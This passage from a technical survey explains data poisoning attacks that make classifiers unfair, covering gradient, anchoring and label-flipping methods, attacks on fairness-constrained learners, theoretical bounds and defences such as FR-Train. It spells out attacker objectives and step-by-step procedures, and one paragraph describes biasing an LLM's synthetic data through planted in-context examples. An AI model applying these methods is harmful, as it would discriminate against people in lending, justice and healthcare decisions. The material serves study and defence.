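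$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{p} \ell(x_k, +1) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(x_j, -1), \qquad \lambda = \frac{p}{m}.$$

Here ℓ measures how badly the trained model's score for a person fits the label, which is +1 for a favourable outcome and −1 for an unfavourable one. The attacker labels every unprivileged person +1 and every privileged person −1, regardless of their real outcomes, and then makes the model as wrong as possible about these labels. A model that is wrong about all of them rejects the whole unprivileged group and approves the whole privileged group.

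The weight λ makes the two groups count equally. With 400 unprivileged people and 100 privileged ones, λ is 4. Without this weight, the attacker would gain mainly by lowering scores in the larger group.

Suppose approval requires a score above 0. With the logistic loss, lowering an unprivileged applicant's score from 2 to 1 raises ℓ from 0.13 to 0.31, so the attacker's objective reflects progress before any decision changes. But the objective also increases with changes that don't help the attacker. Moving a score from 0.5 to −0.5 turns an approval into a rejection and adds 0.50 to the objective, while moving one from −3 to −4 adds 0.97 even though the applicant was already rejected. In a two-dimensional illustration, Solans and colleagues show that the smooth loss tracks the ratio closely, though it needn't do so in general.

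Only one part of the earlier gradient formula has to change, the slope of A with respect to the model's parameters. For a linear model with logistic loss, the slope with respect to the feature weights is

$$\nabla_\theta A = \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} q_j x_j - \sum_{k=1}^{p} (1-q_k)\, x_k,$$

where q is the model's predicted probability of a favourable outcome. The attacker is pushing the weights towards features that are common in the privileged group and away from features that are common in the other. If privileged applicants own their homes more often, for example, the attacker wants home ownership to count for more. Leaving sex or race out of the model's inputs therefore doesn't block the attack, as long as other features differ between the groups.

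The attack may never start if the model already classifies a poisoned record correctly, because the gradient there is close to zero. Solans and colleagues therefore recommend copying randomly chosen real records and flipping their labels. An attacker with many records can insert them all and improve them in turn, or finish one before adding the next. Adding them one by one is faster, but the early records may no longer be the best choices once the later ones are added.

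### Synthetic people and real defendants

Solans and colleagues first experimented on ten kinds of synthetic dataset, each with 2,000 people. They gave each person a favourable or unfavourable label at random, drew two features from a cluster of points for that label, and assigned the person to a group with a probability that depended on those features. They increased the separation between the clusters from 0 to 9 across the datasets. Half of each dataset was for training, 30% for the attacker's validation and 20% for testing.

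The attack increased unfairness at every separation, and most when the separation was large. It had a moderate effect on accuracy. The paper presents these results as charts, averaged over ten runs.

The privileged group's false-positive rate rose, so the model approved more of its undeserving members. But the unprivileged group's false-negative rate fell, so the model also rejected fewer deserving people in the group the attacker wanted to harm. The gap widened because the privileged group gained more. Solans and colleagues think this happened because the attack aims to preserve accuracy, but their objective contains no term for accuracy. Perhaps the poison made the model more likely to approve people in both groups, especially the privileged one.

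The second dataset, COMPAS, covers 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, with 18 features and a label for whether police rearrested the person within two years. On this dataset, the attack generally raised both the unprivileged group's false-negative rate and the privileged group's false-positive rate. If the favourable prediction is "will not be rearrested", the model wrongly predicted rearrest for more people in the unprivileged group. The same objective can therefore increase errors against the unprivileged group on one dataset and only widen its disadvantage relative to the privileged group on another.

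Solans and colleagues also varied the attacker's knowledge and the amount of poison. The white-box attack's effect grew steadily as they added poison. The attack computed on a surrogate became erratic once the poison exceeded about 20%, and in some cases it cut accuracy so sharply that the victim would easily notice. An ordinary attack on accuracy affected fairness much less, probably because it is designed to cause errors in either group rather than errors that favour one.

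Poisoned records computed for logistic regression also worked well against support vector machines and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. They had less effect on decision trees and random forests, which are collections of trees. A tree splits the data into small regions, so a mislabelled record may affect only people with similar records, whereas in a linear model it shifts the decision boundary for everyone.

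A later test casts some doubt on the attack's strength. In the master's thesis *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ruiz Guinazu (2026) ran the attack on five datasets, including COMPAS, with poison equal to 1%, 5% and 15% of the training data. On ordinary logistic regression, the attack had no statistically significant effect on accuracy or on the gap in approval rates. But Ruiz Guinazu optimised a single poisoned point per run, which gives the attacker less freedom than a set of different points. The statistical test also pooled the five datasets, so it could have missed a real effect on one of them. In preliminary runs with more than 15% poison, accuracy collapsed, which fits the instability Solans and colleagues saw.

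### Copying real people with the wrong label

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, proposed two other methods. Their influence attack maximises

$$A = \ell_{\text{acc}} + c\,\text{Cov}(z, d).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on test data. The second is the covariance between group membership z and d, the distance from the model's decision boundary, where d is positive on the favourable side. If z is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the other, and q is the advantaged group's share of the data, the covariance equals q(1 − q) times the difference between the groups' average distances. For example, with groups of equal size and average distances of 1 and 0, it is 0.25. The constant c sets the balance between the attacker's aims, and when c is small the attack is close to an ordinary attack on accuracy.

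The poison consists only of copies of two records, as in the influence attack of Koh and colleagues. One record is an advantaged person with a favourable label, and the other is a disadvantaged person with an unfavourable label. The attacker adjusts both by gradient steps, moving them back after each step into the region that an anomaly detector accepts.

In the anchoring attack, which uses no gradients, the attacker picks an advantaged person with an unfavourable label and places poisoned records close by, in the same group but with a favourable label. The attacker also picks a disadvantaged person with a favourable label and places records nearby in that person's group with an unfavourable label. The model then becomes more likely to predict favourable labels for people like the first and unfavourable labels for people like the second. The attacker can choose these targets at random or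 look for people with many similar neighbours, so that each poisoned record influences more of the group. In their experiments, Mehrabi and colleagues set the permitted distance from the target to zero, so the poisoned records were copies of real records with the labels reversed, except where the anomaly detector forced a record to move.

Tests of the influence and anchoring attacks used a German dataset of good and bad credit risks, a survey used to predict whether someone had ever taken cocaine, and COMPAS. Gender was the sensitive attribute, and the attacker could add up to one poisoned record for every clean one. The influence attack increased unfairness most. The anchoring attack beat the objective of Solans and colleagues in most cases, and it is much faster than a gradient method.

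The comparison with Solans and colleagues is less informative than it looks. Mehrabi and colleagues put the earlier objective into their own two-record attack instead of running the original procedure. Their description also omits the step of setting validation labels by group. If the experiment omitted it too, the objective would measure ordinary errors, which would help explain why it had little effect on fairness.

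Three teams tried to reproduce the results. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, couldn't do so from the paper alone and had difficulty even with the published code. After rewriting parts of the code and making many assumptions, they found support for three of the five main claims. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), in a report with the same title, confirmed most of the claims, including that both attacks affect fairness, and listed corrections to the rest. They also reversed the sign of c, so that the added records reduced the gap instead of widening it. Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022) titled their report *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of 'Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks'*, using the journal's symbol for a failed replication. The attacks therefore seem to affect fairness, but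 the size of the effect is uncertain.

### An attack for models without gradients

Decision trees have no useful gradient, because a small change to a record usually leaves every split where it was. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) works without one by repeatedly training a surrogate model and looking at its predictions. The attacker aims for the most unfair model possible, one that approves everyone in the advantaged group and nobody else. The attacker therefore gives every poisoned record from the advantaged group a favourable label and every one from the disadvantaged group an unfavourable label.

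They justify this rule with a proof about naive Bayes, a classifier that estimates how common each of a person's characteristics is among people with each label and multiplies the results. Suppose the clean data contain 50 people with favourable labels, of whom 30 are men, and 50 with unfavourable labels, of whom 20 are men. Being a man then multiplies the odds of approval by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If the attacker adds 50 approved men and 50 rejected women, men make up 80% of the favourable records and 20% of the unfavourable ones, and the factor rises to 4. With 1,900 added records, split the same way, it would be 49, and a man's other characteristics could almost never get him rejected.

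Chan and Tong prove that group membership alone decides the outcome when there is enough poison of this kind and the features carry no information about the label. The theorem allows an unlimited budget, whereas a budget of 10% in the example raises the factor only from 1.5 to 1.75. The proof also requires a classifier that takes the sensitive attribute as an input, as Chan and Tong's classifiers do. An attacker targeting a lender that leaves sex out of its model would have to rely on other features that differ between men and women.

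The practical version, called the Proportional Fairness Attack, builds the poison in batches:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Choose which group to add to.
3. Find people in that group whose predictions break the attacker's rule, such as disadvantaged people whom the surrogate approves.
4. Copy some of them, give the copies the label that matches the group, and add them to the training data.

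If nobody in the chosen group breaks the rule, the attacker makes up records with random feature values. The attacker continues until the budget runs out, and repeats the whole process to produce 100 candidate datasets.

For the second step, Chan and Tong calculate a measure of disparity for each option and choose the group that would increase it more. As printed, the formula gives the same result whichever group the n records are added to, because it takes the share of all records that follow the attacker's rule and subtracts the share that break it. Their code may do something different.

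The attacker then trains a model on each candidate dataset and scores it on evaluation data:

$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{unfair}} + \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{acc}} + \beta \min(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}).$$

Each Δ is a proportional change from the clean model. The last term is an extra penalty that applies only when accuracy falls. Chan and Tong set α and β to 0.5, so a loss of accuracy has a total weight of 1. The score still strongly favours unfairness because it uses proportional changes. If the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.8, that is a rise of 300%, while a drop in accuracy from 70% to 56% is a fall of only 20%. The score is then 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, so an attacker who follows it will accept a large loss of accuracy.

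The table compares the method with the version of random anchoring that selects the most unfair of its own 100 candidates. The attacker added one poisoned record for every clean one. All figures are changes in percentage points, and "gap" means the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions.

| Data and model | Anchoring: accuracy | Anchoring: gap | Chan and Tong: accuracy | Chan and Tong: gap |
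|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression | −6.5 | +37.2 | −23.5 | +78.2 |
| Drug use, logistic regression | −14.5 | +38.5 | −24.4 | +78.7 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | −13.4 | +60.8 | −28.1 | +76.8 |
| German credit, decision tree | −10.0 | −4.1 | −21.5 | +63.7 |
| Drug use, decision tree | −13.2 | +2.7 | −20.5 | +57.5 |
| COMPAS, decision tree | −1.7 | −5.7 | −30.6 | +77.5 |

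For trees, anchoring barely changed the gap or even narrowed it, while the new attack produced a gap nearly as large as in logistic regression. The new attack was less successful against a classifier that compares each person with the nearest training records, where the gap on COMPAS grew by only 11 points.

Across all twelve combinations of dataset and model, accuracy fell by between 4 and 42 points, compared with at most 14.5 for anchoring. The abstract nevertheless describes the effect on accuracy as comparable to that of earlier attacks or only slightly worse. A bank would be unlikely to use a credit model that had suddenly become 23 points less accurate.

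Some of the accuracy losses also seem too large. In the COMPAS training data, a model that approved the whole advantaged group and rejected everyone else would be right about 51% of the time. Ruiz Guinazu's logistic regression, trained on clean data, was right 68% of the time on a similar selection of defendants. Complete segregation should therefore lower accuracy by about 17 points, not 28, and it is unclear what caused the other 11.

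The attacker in these experiments had the whole training set. Chan and Tong left to future work the case where the surrogate differs from the victim's model. They compared their method only with anchoring attacks, so the results don't show whether it beats the gradient attacks on models where both can be used.

### Who could insert the records?

To add as many poisoned records as there are clean ones in the COMPAS training set, an attacker would have to invent 5,771 defendants, each with a criminal history and a two-year outcome. Adding only 20% as many would still require about 1,150. An outsider can't simply submit such records, because they come from courts and police, but someone inside the system or a company that prepares the data might be able to alter them. Solans and colleagues give the example of a recidivism tool's developer who chooses the training data unfairly.

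Anyone can apply for a loan, so outsiders can in principle add records to credit data, but the label records whether the borrower repaid. To add a disadvantaged person with a good profile and a bad outcome, an attacker would have to obtain a real loan in that person's name and default on it. Adding 5% to a lender's 100,000 past loans would take 5,000 such loans, at least some of which would trigger a fraud investigation. In hiring, fake applications are much easier to submit, but the employer usually decides which applicants count as successful. The attacks are more plausible where the same person supplies both the features and the label, as in the online surveys that Solans and colleagues mention.

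Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair, or to profit from biased loan decisions. An attacker trying to discredit an agency would need only a visible gap between groups, and might not mind if the model's accuracy fell too.

An attacker who changes existing labels does not need to add records of invented people. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists several ways to do it, including tampering with the software that annotators use. An employee of a data provider might also be able to edit the labels but not the other fields.

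In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested label poisoning on a set of 26,684 chest X-rays. They targeted one group of patients at a time, by age, sex or both, and changed some of the group's labels from pneumonia to no finding. The trained model then missed more pneumonia in that group, with little effect on its overall performance. Patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group and those aged 40 to 60 the least. When the target was women, or patients aged 60 to 80, the bias also appeared on X-rays from two other collections. Checking the results for each group separately can reveal these attacks, which the researchers call undetectable.

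Crude label changes can also leave overall performance nearly intact on the tabular data used in fairness research. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flipped favourable labels in the disadvantaged group and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on favourable and unfavourable cases. For logistic regression on census incomes, with gender as the sensitive attribute, flipping 20% of those labels lowered balanced accuracy from 77% to 76%, and flipping all of them lowered it to 73%. On COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute, flipping 20% had no clear effect, but flipping all of them lowered balanced accuracy from 67% to 55%. An insider who can change labels may therefore not need an optimised attack to avoid notice.

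Attackers may also be able to choose from many groups to target. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that when a dataset's classes overlap, nearly all subgroups are about equally vulnerable. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski and Severi, 2020) proved that under some assumptions no defence can stop an attack on a subgroup.

A newer method of attack uses synthetic data. Organisations with few real records sometimes show a language model some examples and ask it to write more. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, studied a malicious contributor who supplies some of those examples. The language model copied the bias into the synthetic records, and classifiers trained on them treated the targeted group unfairly while still performing well overall.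 Recasens and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to control only a small fraction of the examples, but the shares they list for prompts of 80 examples are 30% and 60%, or 24 and 48 biased records. They also drew new examples after every ten requests, which produced 20 synthetic records in total, so the attacker had to keep supplying biased examples.

Collaborative learning gives outsiders more direct access, because hospitals or banks train a shared model while each keeps control of its own data. A dishonest participant can change its own records without breaking into anyone else's database. *Fairis* (2026), which proposes a defence for this setting, cites an attack by Kasyap and co-workers that increased disparity by up to 90%.

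Checking approval rates by group would reveal the larger effects in these experiments but not their cause, because models trained on clean data have gaps too. In Ruiz Guinazu's tests, logistic regression without any poison produced gaps from 7 percentage points on census incomes to 38 on bar exam results. A 30-point gap in a new model might come from an attack or from an unequal history, and an auditor would have to trace the training records to find out which.

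## Why a fairness constraint can give poisoned data more influence

The attacks in the previous section targeted learners that make no attempt to be fair. In fairness-constrained learning, the learner minimises its error while keeping a measured gap between groups below a limit δ:

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta;\, D \cup z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(\theta;\, D \cup z) \le \delta.$$

Here Δ is the gap, such as the difference between two groups' approval rates. The learner can't separate the clean data D from the poison z, so it enforces the limit on Δ over both combined. An attacker who distorts the measured gap can therefore make the learner correct an unfairness that doesn't exist.

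The experiments below use two methods to enforce the limit. The reductions method retrains an ordinary classifier many times, changing the penalties for different errors until the gap is small enough. Post-processing trains an ordinary classifier once and then changes some of its decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's group and the original decision.

### Twenty false records

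Suppose the training data contain 50 qualified people in a small group and 450 in a large one. An ordinary model accepts 40 of the 50 and 360 of the 450. Both true-positive rates are 80%, so the model satisfies equal opportunity, the part of equalised odds that applies to qualified people.

An attacker now adds 20 false records to the small group, each labelled "qualified" but with features that the model rejects. The small group's measured rate falls to 40 out of 70, or 57%, although nothing has changed for real applicants. The new records make up less than 4% of those labelled qualified, so they might have little effect on a learner without a constraint, but a constrained learner has to close a gap of 23 percentage points.

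If it does so by lowering the large group's rate to 57%, it accepts only 257 of the 450 qualified people there. That is about 103 more rejections, or five for every false record. The false records have this much effect because they were added to the small group. Adding the same 20 records to the large group would lower its measured rate only to 77%, and matching that rate in the small group would mean rejecting fewer than two more qualified people.

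The learner could instead accept more people in the small group, where it needs 56 of the 70 labelled qualified. Accepting the ten real qualified people it had rejected would bring the total only to 50, so it would also have to accept some of the false records and any unqualified people who resemble them. Alternatively, it could loosen the limit. With a permitted gap of ten points, the large group's rate would have to fall only to 67%, which would mean rejecting 58 more qualified people.

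The learner could also accept each rejected person in the small group at random, with a probability of 16/30, which returns the measured rate to 80% on average. This wrongly accepts about half of the group's unqualified applicants. If there are 50 of them, all rejected before the attack, that is about 27 mistakes, far fewer than 103. A learner that minimises errors on its training data would lower the large group's rate instead only if the small group had more than about 220 such applicants.

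The coin does much more damage under equalised odds, because accepting half of the small group's unqualified applicants raises that group's false-positive rate to about 53%, and the large group's rate then has to match.

### Choosing records to attack equalised odds

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, designed an attack that exploits this leverage. Their attacker wants to reduce overall accuracy and knows the clean data, the type of model and the fairness constraint, but can only choose real records from a separate pool. The records keep their real labels in the "adversarial sampling" version, but the attacker may flip them in the "adversarial labelling" version.

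The fairness constraint makes the learner's problem non-convex, so the attacker can't simply replace training with its optimality conditions. Chang and colleagues instead build the poison one record at a time. With n clean records and a budget of εn poisoned ones, the attacker picks the candidate (x, y) that maximises

$$\varepsilon\,\ell(\theta;\,x,y) + \lambda\,\Delta\!\left(\theta;\; D \cup \{(x,y)\}^{\varepsilon n}\right).$$

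The first term is the current model's loss on the candidate. The second is the gap that would result if the attacker spent the whole budget on copies of that candidate. The method uses copies because a gap between two rates isn't a sum over records, so each record's share can't be calculated exactly. After each choice, the attacker updates the model with one gradient step and chooses again.

Chang and colleagues tried two versions of that update. One approximates the constrained model the victim will train, and the other ignores the constraint. The version that ignores the constraint did more damage, perhaps because the approximation can lead the search to a model quite unlike the victim's.

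They tested the attack on logistic regression, using COMPAS with race as the sensitive attribute and a census dataset with gender. In the COMPAS charts, constrained models lost noticeably more accuracy than unconstrained ones, and the loss grew as the permitted gap shrank. When the poison was 20% of the size of the clean data, the constrained models did little better than always predicting the more common label.

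The constraint also failed to keep the models fair. The table shows the gap on clean test data, in percentage points, when the poison amounted to 10% of the clean COMPAS data. The gap is the larger of two differences in error rate between the groups, one for each true label. The attack on the unconstrained model was a version designed for such models.

| Attack | No constraint | Permitted gap of 10 | Permitted gap of 1 | No gap permitted |
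|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Random records from the pool | 19 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Adversarial sampling | 26 | 29 | 37 | 53 |
| Adversarial labelling | 28 | 28 | 39 | 55 |

The two strictest constraints produced the smallest gaps without an attack, but the strictest produced the largest gap under attack. Flipping labels added almost nothing to the damage. This is a problem for a defender who plans to look for false labels, because the records in a sampling attack are genuine and there are just too many of one kind.

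Most of the chosen records came from the smallest combination of group and label, which in COMPAS was Black defendants with the rarer label. Unconstrained models misclassified nearly all of these records, in effect ignoring them. With a permitted gap of one point, the constrained model classified about 20% of them correctly when the poison was 10% the size of the clean data, and almost 40% when it was 20% the size. Its accuracy on the clean training data fell as it fitted the poison. The constrained models' accuracy fell most for white defendants, the majority, whereas the unconstrained model's fell most for Black defendants.

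The experimental setup favours the attacker. On the full datasets, models are barely more accurate than a constant guess, so Chang and colleagues removed the "hard" records, those that a model trained on all the data fits badly, from the clean training and test data. They put these records in the attacker's pool, which gave the attacker thousands of genuine records unlike anything in the test data. Hard records chosen at random had little effect on accuracy, so the attacker's selection does matter, but a real dataset would already contain many hard records.

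### Attacking accuracy and fairness together

Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, let the attacker decide how much to care about each kind of harm. At each step, the attacker picks the record that maximises

$$w\,\ell(\theta;\,x,y) + (1-w)\,\gamma\,\Delta\!\left(\theta;\; D \cup z \cup \{(x,y)\}\right).$$

The weight w runs from 0 (fairness only) to 1 (accuracy only), and γ puts the two terms on the same scale. This attacker measures how much one more record would add to the gap, given the poison chosen so far, instead of imagining copies of a candidate. The attacker starts from a fair model trained on the clean data and updates it after each choice with a penalty for unfairness. Van and colleagues also added a third kind of attack, which flips one yes-or-no feature of a record.

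They attacked support vector machines trained on 2,111 clean COMPAS records by adding about 211 poisoned ones. Like Chang and colleagues, they kept hard records for the attacker, who could choose from 2,639 records, including 2,112 hard ones. The table gives results for the reductions method with equalised odds and a permitted gap of five points, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Accuracy | Gap on test data (points) |
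|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 8.2 |
| Chang and colleagues, sampling | 81.0% | 14.3 |
| Sampling, accuracy only (w = 1) | 79.6% | 6.1 |
| Sampling, fairness only (w = 0) | 80.2% | 18.5 |
| Changed features, mostly accuracy (w = 0.8) | 77.3% | 7.7 |
| Changed features, fairness only (w = 0) | 89.7% | 20.7 |

An attack aimed only at accuracy barely changes the gap. The last row is more worrying because the gap more than doubles while accuracy falls by only five points.

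The weight w controls the attack less precisely than Van and colleagues suggest. They report that accuracy falls as w rises, but with changed features, accuracy was lower at w = 0.8 than at w = 1 (81.3%). Their method also isn't always the most damaging. When the victim used post-processing to remove the gap completely, the strongest of their attacks cut accuracy from 87.7% to 68.8%, but the older influence attack of Koh and colleagues cut it to 65.3%. The new method's main advantage is speed. It took 9 to 17 seconds, while the three older attacks from Koh and colleagues' work took 19 to 92 minutes.

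Van and colleagues also tested demographic parity, again with a permitted gap of five points. The accuracy-only sampling attack lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 72.2%, or about 5 points, compared with 15 under equalised odds. The drop was smaller partly because this constraint had already greatly reduced the model's accuracy before any attack. The tables contain no unconstrained models, so the evidence that a constraint makes poisoning worse comes from Chang and colleagues.

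### What no learner can avoid

An experiment shows how much damage one attack did to a few learners. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) studied how much damage no learner can avoid, regardless of its training method or the amount of data it has.

The adversary follows a standard model called malicious noise. It has an independent chance α of controlling each training record, and it can replace the records it controls with anything. It knows the true population, the learner's method and all the other records, but can't choose which records to control.

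Let P₀ be the smaller group's share of the population and P₁ the larger group's. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that for some sets of classifiers, any learner can face a population and an adversary for which, with a probability of at least one half, it ends up with

$$\text{extra error} \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{extra gap} \ge \frac{\alpha}{2P_0P_1(1-\alpha)}.$$

Both are measured on clean data against the best available classifier, and the gap is the difference in approval rates. The formulas hold when α/(1 − α) is at most 2P₀P₁. Above that, the adversary can make the classifier completely unfair.

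With 1% of the data corrupted, the unavoidable extra gap is 2 percentage points if the groups are equal in size, about 6 points if the smaller group is 10% of the population, and 26 points if the smaller group is 2%. The extra error is about 1% in all three cases.

For equal opportunity, the important number is the share of the population that is both qualified and in the small group. If the 500 qualified people in the earlier example come from a population of 1,000, that share is 5%. In the worst case, corrupting 2% of the data then forces an extra gap of about 20 points, close to the 23 points that the 20 false records produced.

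The proof uses two populations that differ only in two rare types of applicant, C and D. In the first population, the Cs are qualified members of the small group and the Ds are unqualified members of the large one. In the second, the reverse is true. The adversary adds fake Cs and Ds with the opposite group and label until both populations produce identical training data. The learner must choose between a classifier that accepts the Cs and one that accepts the Ds, and each suits only one population. More data can't help, so in at least one population the learner picks the wrong classifier at least half the time.

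This construction is extreme. With 1% corruption and a small group of 10%, even the right classifier has a gap of 94 points, and the wrong one has 100. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every case, but it doesn't show what would happen to a typical lender.

In a second construction, the learner's classifier is as accurate as any available but has an extra gap of at least α/(2P₀), or 5 points in the same example.

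Konstantinov and Lampert also showed that learners can come close to these limits. One method minimises a weighted sum of the measured error and gap. With enough data and a set of classifiers of limited complexity, its extra error and gap grow with α and P₀ at the same rates as the lower bounds, though with larger constants. A second method keeps the error and the gap small separately, but it needs estimates of α and P₀ and assumes that one classifier is best for both accuracy and fairness.

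### How randomised decisions limit the loss

The restriction to a fixed set of classifiers matters a great deal. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that a learner allowed to reject everyone could always be perfectly fair. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, considered a more useful extension. For each classifier h in the original set, the learner may also use

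$$h_{p,q}(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{with probability } 1-p,\\ \text{accept with probability } q & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the coin from the 20-record example. The learner may use different values of p and q for each group.

Under demographic parity, the coin removes the adversary's extra influence. If the small group is 10% of the population and the adversary controls 1% of the data, the group's measured approval rate can shift by at most about 9 percentage points. The learner can cancel that shift by changing roughly 9% of the decisions in the small group, which is 0.9% of all decisions. A smaller group would be easier to distort, but each correction would also affect fewer people, so the loss of accuracy stays proportional to α. Even a learner without a fairness constraint can't do better than that against malicious noise.

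Equal opportunity is harder because the learner has to correct the acceptance rate among qualified people, and it can't identify them reliably. Suppose a model accepts 95% of the small group's qualified members and the adversary raises the measured rate to 100%. To bring the measured rate back to 95%, the learner would need to find and reject the few corrupted records. It may do better to raise the other group's rate to 100%, even though that means accepting more unqualified people.

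In the worst case, the small group's share of the population is about √α. If α is 1%, the group is about 10% of the population, and the adversary can shift the group's true-positive rate by about 10 points. The learner can either give up accuracy on that group or shift everyone else's rate by about 10 points. Both options result in a loss of roughly 10% of decisions, and Blum and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid a loss that grows with √α.

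Randomising the classifier's predictions doesn't help under equalised odds. Suppose a group makes up about 1% of the data, and the adversary adds a copy of every member's record with the opposite label. Qualified and unqualified people in that group now look identical, so any classifier's true-positive rate for the group equals its false-positive rate. Equalised odds then requires the same rates for the other 99% of the population, so the classifier does no better than guessing for them.

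| Fairness condition | Worst-case loss of accuracy with randomised classifiers |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Proportional to α |
| Calibration | Proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α |
| Equalised odds | Large even when α is small |
| Predictive parity | Large even when α is small |

Calibration requires scores to match outcomes within each group. For example, about 70% of the people in each group who score 70% should be qualified. Predictive parity requires the same share of accepted people to be qualified in both groups. After an attack, calibration is easier to satisfy than predictive parity because the learner can give the two groups different scores. The adversary can make the small group's scores uninformative without affecting the other group's scores.

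These results assume unlimited data, classifiers that take a person's group as an input, a reasonable share of qualified people in each group, and at least one fair classifier in the original set. They show that a good classifier exists but don't give a practical way to find it.

Blum and colleagues' results on demographic parity are compatible with Konstantinov and Lampert's, although Blum and colleagues present theirs as more optimistic, because the two papers measure different things. Blum and colleagues prove a bound on the accuracy lost by a classifier that looks fair on the corrupted data. On clean data, the same classifier can still be unfair, by up to about 9 points from the distortion of the small group in the example above. Konstantinov and Lampert's lower bound for the true gap in that case is about 6 points, which is below that maximum.

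Blum and colleagues also describe the earlier work as proving a loss of accuracy that stays large even when α is small. However, the theorem quoted above gives a minimum loss of only about α. Unfairness can be large even when α is small, if one group is small enough.

The theory fits the experiments fairly well. Post-processing already randomises decisions, yet under equalised odds it had the largest gap in Chang and colleagues' tests and lost a lot of accuracy in Van and colleagues'. The attack on demographic parity reduced accuracy less, as Blum and colleagues' results would suggest, but this is weak confirmation because it comes from one dataset and the starting accuracy was lower.

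### Learning from a clean sample

Having some trusted data helps a learner, because the lower bounds assume it has only one dataset of unknown quality. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method built around a clean sample.

In one example, five men and five women apply for loans. A classifier that ignores fairness is right about all ten and approves four men and two women. A classifier with a fairness constraint approves equal numbers of men and women but gets two people wrong. An attacker then flips the labels of two creditworthy men. After retraining, the unconstrained classifier gets one person wrong, while the constrained one gets four wrong and is no fairer than before.

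FR-Train trains a classifier against two opponents, called discriminators. The first tries to guess each person's group from the classifier's prediction. If it can do no better than chance, the predictions carry no information about the group, which is demographic parity. The second compares the training records, with the classifier's predictions attached, with clean records and their true labels, and tries to tell which is which. If poison has misled the classifier, its predictions won't match the pattern in the clean data, and the second discriminator can detect the difference. The classifier minimises

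$$L_1 + \lambda_1 L_2 + \lambda_2 L_3,$$

where L₁ is its ordinary loss, and L₂ and L₃ measure how well the two discriminators do. FR-Train also gives more weight to training records that the second discriminator considers clean. It waits until that discriminator is reliable enough, since early weights could do harm.

In the main test on synthetic data, the attacker flipped the labels of 10% of the training records, all in one group, and the clean sample was also 10% the size of the training data. Roh and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy or fairness. Their later summary, *Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning* (2021), describes FR-Train as the only method in its comparison that achieved both. To show that collecting a clean sample is practical, the team paid crowd workers to label real records and took the majority answer.

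FR-Train has no guarantee against other attacks. The attacker in these tests tried to reduce accuracy, and Konstantinov and Lampert note that this leaves out attacks on fairness itself. A random clean sample may also include very few of the people who matter most. In the 20-record example, a 10% sample would include only about five qualified members of the small group. A defender might do better to check all 70 records labelled qualified in that group, although this would not expose a sampling attack, in which every label is correct.

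### Knowing how much data is corrupt

*Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) presents a method that needs no clean data, but the learner must have an upper limit on the share of corrupted records, α. In the basic model, the adversary changes people's recorded group and can choose which records to change, so it is stronger in that respect than malicious noise. The guarantee also covers an adversary who changes labels and features.

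The learner also needs to know a number λ. For demographic parity, the members of each group that the best fair classifier accepts must make up at least a share λ of the whole population. If a group is 20% of the population and the classifier accepts half of it, λ can be at most 10%.

The method minimises error on the corrupted data under two conditions. The first is a looser version of the fairness rule. If the learner wants the ratio of the groups' approval rates to be at least τ, the method requires only a measured ratio of

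$$\tau\left(\frac{1-\alpha/\lambda}{1+\alpha/\lambda}\right)^2,$$

ignoring a small allowance for sampling error. For τ = 0.8, λ = 10% and α = 1%, this is about 0.54. The looser rule ensures that the adversary can't disqualify a classifier that is really fair. The second condition requires the accepted members of each group to make up at least λ − α of the data. This excludes classifiers that accept so few people in one group that a handful of changed records could transform the ratio.

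With enough data, the resulting classifier's error is at most about 2α higher than that of the best fair classifier. This follows from the fact that corruption can change any classifier's measured error by at most α. It can make the best fair classifier look worse by α and a rival look better by α. The true fairness ratio falls short of τ by no more than about

$$\frac{8\alpha\tau}{\lambda-2\alpha}.$$

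The guaranteed ratio in the example is about 0.73 with 0.1% corruption, but with 1% corruption the possible shortfall is 0.8, which leaves no guarantee. Celis and colleagues proved that no method can improve the fairness guarantee by more than a constant factor without losing much more accuracy. They also proved that, for most common types of classifier, no method can guarantee both accuracy and fairness without a known λ.

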